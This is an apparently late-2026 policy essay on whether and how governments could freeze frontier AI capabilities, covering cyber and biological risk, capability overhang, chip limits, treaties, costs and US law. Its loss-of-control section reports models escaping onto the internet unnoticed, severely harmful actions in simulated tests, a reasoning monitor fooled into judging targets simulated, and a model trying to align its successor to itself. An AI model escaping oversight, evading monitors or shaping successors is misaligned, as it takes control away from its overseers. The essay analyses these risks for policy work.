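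*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that defenders can't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. It cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, twice as fast as before. A freeze that covered everyone would stop most of that growth. Defenders would also have a more limited backlog of flaws to fix, because a given model can find only so many in existing code, whereas each stronger model finds more. Better techniques and longer searches would still turn up some new flaws. Programmers would also keep writing new code, but they could check it with the same model before releasing it.

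A freeze therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers when software is popular and has a capable team behind it, though only after several dangerous months. Mozilla takes this view of its own prospects, and its *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But few organizations can fix hundreds of bugs in a month. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Old equipment that nobody updates would keep getting easier to attack during a freeze as criminals gained practice.

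### Biological weapons

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that advice from a model did not easily make up for a lack of hands-on skill. But a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it did not test whether AI helps people who already have training.

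The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones would be in service if a freeze began in late 2026. In its misuse report, Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it can no longer give that assurance. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the nonprofit SecureBio assessed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and rated the risk of the model enabling a catastrophe with a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk for new types as low but substantially uncertain.

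A freeze would make such studies more useful. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had replaced the models tested in the study. During a freeze, a trial could take a year and still apply to the models people were using. If it showed no benefit, the regulator could lower its estimate of the hazard. If it showed a large benefit, the regulator could restrict those models or order developers to withdraw them.

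Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, though it does not say that any of them intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards limited that work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models had mainly given clerical help. In another case, an online platform gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days and began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's safeguards are of limited use if people can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and open-weight models would eventually give them that option.

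Biological defenses are slow to build. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but developing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI could speed up vaccine development after an attack, but that many people would die before the vaccine was ready. Over a freeze of a year or two, time probably helps attackers slightly more than defenders if open-weight models are allowed to catch up to the frontier. If open-weight models stay well below it, time could help defenders more, because safeguards on private models would improve. Uncertainty about the starting danger matters more than either trend.

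### Loss of control

Holding capabilities fixed for a time should help most against a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The people watching the model can learn from each of its failed attempts, but if its weights are locked, the model learns nothing from them unless someone gives it a lasting memory.

The companies have a lot to learn. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days in July 2026 before the company realized, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic found the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity for other incidents and found nothing else as serious. The first scan found possible signs of internet access in only about 2 percent of the records, and most of the models in the rest probably had no chance to do the same thing.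 The rate of seven harmful runs in 481 million therefore probably understates how often models do harm when they have the chance.

Anthropic then checked whether its newer safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and the filters in its coding product would have stopped two. A new live monitor also caught such behavior reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Developers can add all these tools to a frozen model without changing its weights.

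Evidence that training can reduce the underlying behavior is less direct. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If a frozen model improved as much within a few months, that part of its hazard would fall faster than in Gan's scenario, where safety research at its usual share halves the danger every eight months. But the test compared different models, and the newer ones acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A freeze that permits fine-tuning would let researchers try the same training on one model and measure it before and after.

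More autonomous use works against these gains, because the same flaw has more chances to do damage when companies give agents more permissions and let them work for longer. Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Barnett warns that if a dangerous model escaped and could copy itself and find its own computing power, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. For private, closely monitored models, time still clearly favors defenders, and does so more than it does for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

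### How fast institutions adapt

Companies have changed their practices within weeks of an incident. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on July 30. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by August 31 the company had announced new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

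Governments have moved more slowly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer believe they can keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals. That summer, members of the US Congress introduced one bill to let the government suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk and another to require developers to be able to shut their models down. Without a freeze, a bill that takes a year to pass is written for models that will be out of date by then. A freeze would solve that problem, but it might also make legislators feel less urgency.

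Society can also adapt in an unhelpful way, by becoming more dependent on AI. Barnett expects governments to find restraint harder as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on it. A freeze avoids some resistance by leaving existing models in use, but people would keep growing more dependent on those models. If the hazard failed to fall and the reserve ran out, the regulator would have to switch off services that people relied on more than when the freeze began.

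## Would lifting the freeze cause a sudden jump in capability?

Lifting a freeze all at once could cause a sudden jump in capability, because developers would have more chips, better methods and more data than when the freeze began. The jump would mostly bring AI to where it would have been without the freeze, but it would still be dangerous because developers would pass through risky levels of capability faster and have less time to study the models at each one.

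### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly if a restriction ended. It grows during a freeze because the freeze stops large training runs but not the work that feeds into them. Factories keep making chips, and AI companies keep buying them to serve customers. Researchers keep finding better methods through small experiments, and companies stockpile data and practice environments. When the freeze ends, a developer can use all of this in one training run.

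Suppose a freeze lasts two years, usable compute doubles every year, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Developers end up with 4 times the compute and 9 times the efficiency, so effective compute can jump 36-fold when the freeze ends. If algorithmic research also stops during the freeze, the jump is only fourfold. It is also fourfold if the freeze only caps compute at the frontier, because developers would already be using the better algorithms and would gain only the extra compute when the cap is lifted.

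Measured growth is faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In a post for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho gives his personal best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Jump if compute doubles yearly | Jump if compute grows 2.6-fold yearly |
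|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 7-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 27-fold |
| 3-fold | 36-fold | 61-fold |
| 10-fold | 400-fold | 680-fold |
| 50-fold | 10,000-fold | 17,000-fold |

The larger figures are probably too high for a freeze. The tenfold guess includes post-training, which developers could partly apply to existing models during the freeze. It also covers a period when researchers could run large experiments.

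Developers could also run far more copies of the first model trained after the freeze than they ran of its predecessor at release. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. At that rate, it would grow 21-fold over two years.

### Less time at each level

In the 36-fold example, developers without a freeze would also have reached 36 times their starting effective compute after two years. The jump therefore returns them to the old trend and need not take them past it, but the freeze changes how long they spend at each level on the way.

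Suppose the risky levels lie between 6 and 36 times today's effective compute, and the trend is sixfold growth a year. Every freeze in the table lasts two years.

| What happens | Developers reach the risky levels | Time spent there |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Freeze now, then return to the old trend within six months | Month 26 | 2.4 months |
| Freeze now, then resume at the old pace | Month 36 | 12 months |
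| Freeze now, then resume at half the old pace | Month 48 | 24 months |
| Freeze from month 18, then return to the old trend within six months | Month 12 | 31 months |

In the second row, the world gets 14 more months to prepare before reaching the risky levels, but spends almost 10 fewer months at them. That also reduces exposure to each model, so losing those months matters mainly if people would have used them to make the models safer.

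### Would developers catch up?

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit suddenly ends or fails and developers can then largely catch up with the old trend. A limit that nobody lifts or evades therefore causes no jump, however large the overhang.

A freeze could end suddenly if the law behind it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival's breakthrough. An international agreement could also collapse. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a US–China deal to slow AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that would be about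 13 percent over two years.

Catching up is harder than the multiplication suggests. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. Stronger models also speed up research and attract money and talent, and a freeze interrupts this. AI Impacts expects developers to catch up partially, but doesn't know how much. A capability freeze probably allows more catching up than the general argument implies, since companies keep earning money from their existing models.

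The historical evidence is inconclusive. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers its title question with "No". A commenter on the LessWrong copy granted that land speed records had shown a partial, temporary overhang, and that something similar might have happened with the US navy between the world wars. But AI Impacts doubts that a close historical parallel to a pause in training compute exists, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about AI.

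### Freezing too early

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) makes the strongest argument for waiting. It defines a critical window as the range of capability in which preparation does the most good. Models in that range resemble dangerous ones closely enough for experiments to be informative, and they can help with the research. A pause that starts and ends before the window adds no time inside it, and the overhang may shorten that time. More time is lost if the pause is long, or if the window opens soon after the pause, before developers have used up the overhang.

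Calero also suggests that the overhang might grow more slowly under a long restriction. If AI improves less, companies may want fewer chips, and chipmakers improve largely by producing in volume, so five years of lower demand could slow hardware progress. A two-year capability freeze would have less effect, because customers would still be paying for inference. Investment could fall sooner, though, if investors had been putting in money because they expected stronger models.

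Time before the window has some value too, because governments can write laws and companies can secure their model weights without a stronger model to study. The *AI 2040* co-author puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown that makes no exception for safety research, and 95 percent with a well-run version of Plan A. These are one person's guesses, and the co-author warns in the same post that an early or badly run slowdown can still leave the world worse off. For example, a long pause before the transformer was invented would have produced safety research that was mostly useless for today's models.

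Calero's argument has less force against a freeze triggered by a risk allowance. Assessors would order such a freeze because existing models were already using up the allowance at a worrying rate, which suggests that the window had opened. The table's last row shows this situation, in which the freeze adds 19 months at the risky levels even though developers catch up afterward. A regulator that starts the freeze early to protect its reserve could still misjudge the timing. Calero accepts that a pause may be right if danger rises abruptly, if nobody has good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that slower progress wouldn't provide enough time.

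In a 2026 paper that judges timing by the interests of people alive today, Bostrom also prefers a late pause. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AI with human-level general ability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

### Raising the limit gradually

AI Impacts advises governments to decide in advance what follows a ceiling, and suggests raising it gradually instead of ending it on a fixed date. Raising it gradually is the most natural way to avoid a sudden jump, but it is harder to do than it seems.

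A regulator that sets only a compute limit doesn't control how much algorithms improve during the freeze. In the 36-fold example, a run with the same compute as the last one before the freeze would have nine times the effective compute. To hold the first new model to three times the old effective compute, the regulator would have to set the compute limit at a third of what the last run used. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limit would be 3 percent. Companies that had waited two years to resume training might see such a low limit as a continuation of the freeze.

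The pace of later increases is also a problem because chips and algorithms keep improving. If the regulator lets effective compute rise sixfold a year, which was the old pace, the 36-fold overhang never shrinks. At threefold a year, the overhang doubles every year. At tenfold, it takes seven years to disappear, and capability grows faster than it did before the freeze. Inspectors would therefore have to keep enforcing limits for years after the freeze officially ended.

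A growing overhang makes the freeze harder to enforce. As Calero explains, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each has more to gain by cheating. One solution is to keep raising the limit slowly until AI progress runs into natural barriers and the overhang disappears, though nobody knows when that would happen.

### Limiting the supply of chips

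A regulator could instead slow the growth of the overhang by limiting how many chips companies may own. In the two-year example, holding the stock of chips fixed would reduce the jump from 36-fold to ninefold. The limit would be comparatively easy to check, because about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in data centers large enough to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A.

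Plan A takes the opposite approach, pausing software progress from about 2030 but letting total compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra compute lets companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in text that people can read. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) warns that it would also speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the compute growth would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

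The same rule gives a smaller speedup for a short freeze. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year during a two-year freeze, an explosion would then take about three months instead of a year.

Forethought leans toward pausing chip production first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later but would struggle to get rid of them. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Limiting chip production would also reduce how much customers could use existing models, and preserving that use is one of the main reasons for choosing a capability freeze.

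### Agreeing to destroy the chips

*AI 2040* tries to make the extra chips safe through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its data centers as it withdrew, or the other would destroy them. Both would keep a smaller, agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", roughly matching the balance before the deal.

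Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long, because by then the explosion might be over or the cheater might have copied its model weights elsewhere. The injured country might also decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a country from punishing a cheater.

China would have another reason to hesitate, because destroying the data centers would put it further behind the United States. By 2040 in the scenario, China has a little more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which would mean giving AI systems weapons to prevent an AI takeover.

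The AI Futures Project considers such a mechanism less important for a freeze within one country, which would probably last only about a year. A domestic regulator can shut down an offender's data center without moving it to Mongolia.

### What could justify lifting the freeze

Waiting does not enlarge the risk allowance, so training can resume only if the next step has become safe enough to fit within what remains of it, or if society authorizes more risk.

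Suppose the allowance is 10 percent, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and developers have used 0.06 when the freeze begins. The existing models have a hazard of 0.25 percent a month, which halves every year. Two years of the freeze then use another 0.032, leaving 0.013. Before the freeze, assessors thought that training a stronger model and running it for a year would add 0.04. If safety research has cut that estimate to a quarter, the step adds 0.01 and the regulator can allow it. If the research has only halved the estimate, the freeze has to continue. Even in the better case, only 0.003 is left for all later years, so developers would probably have to stop again soon. (All these numbers are invented.)

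The assessors' hardest task is to estimate the danger of a model that nobody has trained. Two years of good results from frozen models help, but the *AI 2040* co-author warns that safety findings may transfer poorly from one phase of AI to the next. Findings should transfer better to a slightly stronger model than to one with 36 times the effective compute, which is another reason to raise the limit in small steps. Calero would let a company use more research compute once it had an approved safety case, a structured argument that the company can manage the added risk.

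Most plans are vague about who decides when to lift the freeze. Scher and colleagues say the MIRI treaty draft is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, but someone has to judge when that is. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would let training resume when outside assessors put a company's monthly risk below a ceiling, though a regulator with a risk allowance would also have to check total risk against it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes how to monitor and destroy compute but has "no actual decision procedures".

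Granting a new allowance is a political choice that evidence about safety can inform but not settle. A second allowance of 10 percent would raise the total accepted risk, measured from the start, to 19 percent. The overhang would add to the pressure for a new allowance, because companies would have more to gain from resuming the longer they waited, even if the danger had not changed. A law passed before the freeze could require the legislature to vote again and the government to publish the combined figure, so that nobody could present a second allowance as the remainder of the first.

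## Why choose a freeze over a full stop or slower progress?

A freeze suits a government that has to act quickly and thinks the next models will be much more dangerous than the ones in service. It lets existing products keep running, and a regulator can order it before anyone has learned to judge each new model's safety. It is a poor long-term arrangement for one country acting alone, because rivals catch up and an overhang builds. Slower progress is better if most of the risk allowance remains and people can use the extra time.

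The table compares five options. Its risk column starts from a hazard of 1 percent a month, split equally between advancing capabilities and operating existing models, as in Gan's baseline. The research cap is 15 percent of a company's compute, which slows progress about threefold by the earlier formula. The other columns are rough judgments.

| Option | Monthly risk at first | Benefits and revenue kept | Starting quickly | Durability |
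|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Near zero, apart from published weights | Almost none | Easy to check, very hard to order | Probably weeks |
| Capability freeze | 0.5% | Today's services | Simple within one country | About a year alone, longer by treaty |
| Cap on research compute | 0.67%, then rising | Today's services, and new models later | Needs auditors who can classify research | A year or more |
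| Waiting period | Almost 1%, then rising | Nearly everything | Needs monitoring of how companies use their own models | Long, since obeying costs little |
| Case-by-case approval | Between 0.5% and 1% | Depends on what assessors approve | Slow, because it needs skilled assessors | Long, if assessors stay independent |

### Switching everything off

A full stop is the only option that also removes the danger of running existing models. It is easy to check, since a chip that draws no power is not training anything. If running existing models would use up the remaining allowance within a few months, no milder rule is enough.

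A full stop would not affect models whose weights anyone can download, and every customer would lose service on the same day. A government that ordered one would almost immediately face pressure to reverse it. A full stop therefore makes most sense as an emergency measure, or for the first few weeks of an international agreement while inspectors get into the data centers.

Most people who want to stop AI want to stop its development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Anthropic's chief executive was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day waiting period. He thinks the driver has to stop, because the car will reach the edge at any speed.

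The comparison to a car approaching a canyon is a good argument against slowing down if researchers get no warning before AI reaches a dangerous level. If tests of each model give some warning, slower progress leaves more time to react. The comparison also makes stopping look safer than it is, because a parked car is in no danger from the canyon, while frozen models keep adding risk each month and a developer in another country may still be building more capable ones.

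### A short freeze and a long one

The AI Futures Project wants a freeze mainly because it is simple to order and audit. It would then replace the freeze with compute shares or limits on which models may assist research, and eventually with limits on assessed risk. The group would skip the freeze if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. In the summer of 2026, some of its members thought that starting to pace aggressively at once was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good.

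By December, Lifland, a member of the group, was arguing for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. The pause would show China that the United States was serious and give it time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

This plan uses up a limited lead to send a signal that China might ignore. If China used the year to catch up, American negotiators would have less to offer afterward. The AI Futures Project partly answers this concern by arguing that, with security as weak as it is, China could get each new capability soon after an American company developed it if the companies raced ahead, while a pause spent improving security might preserve more of the lead. That depends on the companies securing their models during the pause.

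MIRI wants a much longer halt, under an international agreement that leaves present models running. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a year is unlikely to be enough, and only an agreement that includes China can last for many years. Lifland agrees that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. MIRI expects that its treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It also sees some danger that the treaty would strengthen authoritarian governments, though less danger than on the current path.

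The main difficulty is getting the treaty. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin on-site nuclear inspections until 1988. By then they had negotiated for decades, the public knew what the weapons could do, and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. In October 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* reported that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The White House did take steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline is useful, but it requires much less cooperation than allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

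### Slowing down without stopping

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He prefers a legal waiting period and a government power to block particular models.

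The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) also weighs both the feasibility and the desirability of restraint. On feasibility, the 2026 halts at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can stop some of its work for days or weeks. But nobody has shown that a government could hold every developer to a freeze for a year, especially foreign ones. Amodei's claim is therefore much stronger against a global freeze than against a short American one.

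Amodei's reasons for wanting more time, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), suggest that a longer delay than he proposes would be desirable. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two to study them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet.

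Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide only a few months. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, the government would have to make the wait much longer, cap research compute, or order a freeze. Even the research cap would delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year, which Dean and Larsen think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to establish a more durable agreement.

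Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the third of Amodei's reasons. He argues that Amodei can justify Anthropic's strategy only by believing that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that belief is right. A freeze gives up a lot for a small reduction in risk if it is, but a few months of delay are nowhere near enough if it isn't.

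Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to pauses for a different reason. He thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position. Pacing instead means going faster when security and society's defenses are in good shape and slower when they are not. IFP's restriction would also be conditional, applying only if developers cross a threshold.

What happens during a freeze determines whether the position is worse at the end of it. Rivals may have caught up and an overhang may have built up, but companies may also have secured their models and found better ways to control them. A slowdown has a milder form of the same problem, because rivals also gain on a slow leader. Leicht's objection is strongest against a freeze that starts without a plan for using the time and ends on a fixed date.

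He also expects governments to try pacing soon, perhaps after more harmful incidents, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. In a crisis, that version is likely to be a freeze, because officials can describe it in a sentence. Anyone who prefers a more flexible rule therefore has a reason to build the auditing for it now.

The options also differ in the capability levels at which they add time. The AI Futures Project warns that limiting research to a constant share of compute adds most of its time at fairly low capability levels, when time is worth less. A rule that only older models may assist research slows the later stages more. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would probably use each model before the company's researchers did. A freeze adds all its time at one level, so it can be the best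 or worst of the three, depending on how well the regulator chooses that level.

### Approving models one at a time

Approval based on safety evidence is the only option that rewards a company for making a model safer. A company might find a method that needs ten times as much compute but produces a model whose reasoning people can check. A freeze would ban that model along with every other, while an assessor could approve it. The AI Futures Project also gives the opposite case, in which a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself. Slower progress would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model and fix the fault, and an assessor could insist on that.

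The weakness is that approval depends on somebody's opinion. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use an unfavorable assessment to punish a company it disliked. Officials could also take bribes to ignore breaches of a compute limit, but investigators could prove that more easily. In the summer the group thought limits on assessed risk were probably the ideal system, but by the time Lifland replied to Amodei, it had published a post titled "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

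Under the power that Amodei describes, training goes ahead unless the government finds an unacceptable risk, whereas under an approval rule it waits until the company has shown that the risk is acceptable. If the evidence is too poor to settle the matter, training proceeds under the first rule but not under the second, which then has the same effect as a freeze. A regulator with little allowance left should prefer the approval rule. It could begin by banning all frontier training and then grant exceptions as the evidence improves, so a freeze and case-by-case approval can be successive stages of one policy.

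### What a freeze would cost

A freeze would let an AI company sell the computing capacity it had been using for research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company would then have about 4.5 times as much capacity to sell as before, and it would have to cut its prices to sell it all. If each 1 percent price cut raised the amount sold by 2 percent, revenue would roughly double. If the amount sold rose by only 1 percent, revenue would stay the same. With a smaller rise, the company would earn more by leaving some chips idle.

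The cost of a freeze would grow over time. Once open-weight models matched the frozen ones, customers could run them on chips rented from anyone, so the leading companies would lose much of their pricing power. Companies that had bought chips expecting to sell stronger models would suffer most. Compute would keep some of its value, though, because, as Parrack points out, it also runs AI workers across the economy, and a freeze would leave those workers in place.

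Investors have so far seen only small delays. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the company announced its 14-day wait and its six-week pretraining delay, which suggests shareholders did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a year without new models would be a much greater loss.

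The larger drawback for society is that the benefits of better AI would arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterward. People could reasonably disagree about how much a delay matters, depending on how long they have left to live. Suppose advanced AI has a 60 percent chance of going well, and every year of life after it arrives is worth the same. Someone with 40 years to live loses one of those years if a freeze delays AI by a year, so the freeze is worth it to them if it raises the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. Someone with five years to live would need a gain of 15 points.

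The calculation leaves out the ordinary years of life that a catastrophe would also take, and counting them would make waiting more attractive to both people. It still explains why the same freeze could be well worthwhile for a healthy 40-year-old but not for a person with a serious illness. A waiting period, which delays new models by weeks or months, is much less of a burden on the person who is ill, as is a freeze that exempts narrow medical models.

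### The July letter and the White House accord

Neither of the year's two best-known statements on pacing asks for a freeze. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks only for the tools for pacing and sets no speed, trigger or deadline for using them. It is also about international work, while the AI Futures Project's proposals begin with American regulation. A signatory could consistently favor any of the options in the table, or hope that governments never need them.

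The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, while OpenAI's second halt was still in force. The leaders of six large American technology companies signed it, according to The Star. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Amodei says the accord favors steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

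None of these provisions requires a halt, and a voluntary accord could not impose one on a company that refused. At the same event, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

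The audits could still help enforce a later freeze, which would need people inside the companies who know what the chips are doing. But a company that lets auditors in voluntarily can also send them away. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post says Anthropic could narrow METR's access once an audit threatened to interrupt training. Another replies that bank examiners don't have this problem because the law entitles them to enter.

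### Could the US government order a freeze under existing law?

Existing statutes probably let the government obstruct particular models for a while but don't give it a secure basis for a year-long freeze. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to pace development, though it grants that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. A commenter on the project's post replied that no law allows this, and the exchange that followed covers most of the legal difficulties. The commenters' predictions deserve some caution because they come from blog readers.

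One of the two statutes the commenter considers is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. The commenter expects judges to be just as reluctant to hold that it authorizes control over training runs, since no president has ever used it to slow a technology. The act's focus on foreign interests also makes it an awkward fit for an American company training a model on its own chips.

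The other statute is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct materials, services and facilities toward national defense. The commenter describes it as a wartime tool for increasing factory production, and thinks a court would reject using it to reduce what data centers produce. A freeze that required companies to devote all their compute to customers would at least look more like an order to produce something. The government would still have to explain how answering ordinary customers' questions serves national defense, and a judge might well conclude that the real purpose was to stop training.

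The commenter leaves out export controls, which had already led Anthropic to take two models out of service in 2026. The government can therefore interrupt the use of a model without a new AI law. But export controls govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they are a much weaker basis for stopping a company from training a model that it keeps to itself.

A second commenter argues that the legal analysis overlooks how governments use power in practice. The commenter writes that the executive branch had already pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to change their plans that year, and that in an emergency it would send in the FBI before resolving the legal questions. That might be true of a single dangerous training run, but companies would have to comply with a freeze for a year or more, and they could challenge it in court in the first week.

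New legislation would be more secure but slower. The first commenter estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, because Congress must pass a bill and fund an agency, which then needs 12 to 24 months to write regulations. Even after the Enron scandal, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The second commenter answers that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

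The long estimate applies more to case-by-case approval than to a freeze, because approval needs an expert agency and detailed rules about evidence. A freeze can be a short prohibition that takes effect when the president signs it, and federal law already allows agencies to skip the usual public comment period when they have good cause. Companies would have to obey from the first day, though inspectors would still need time to start work.

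Companies could not easily agree on a freeze among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. States could also impose a freeze, and Mowshowitz and Amodei both want any federal AI law to leave states free to set stricter safety rules. But a company could respond to one state's freeze by moving its training to another state.

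Congress could avoid most of the delay by passing a freeze law before anyone needs it. The law could name the limit, the agency in charge and the trigger, such as a finding that the remaining risk allowance has fallen to a set level. It would also help in court by giving the executive branch clear permission to impose the freeze, which judges look for under the major questions doctrine when a decision has great economic or political importance.
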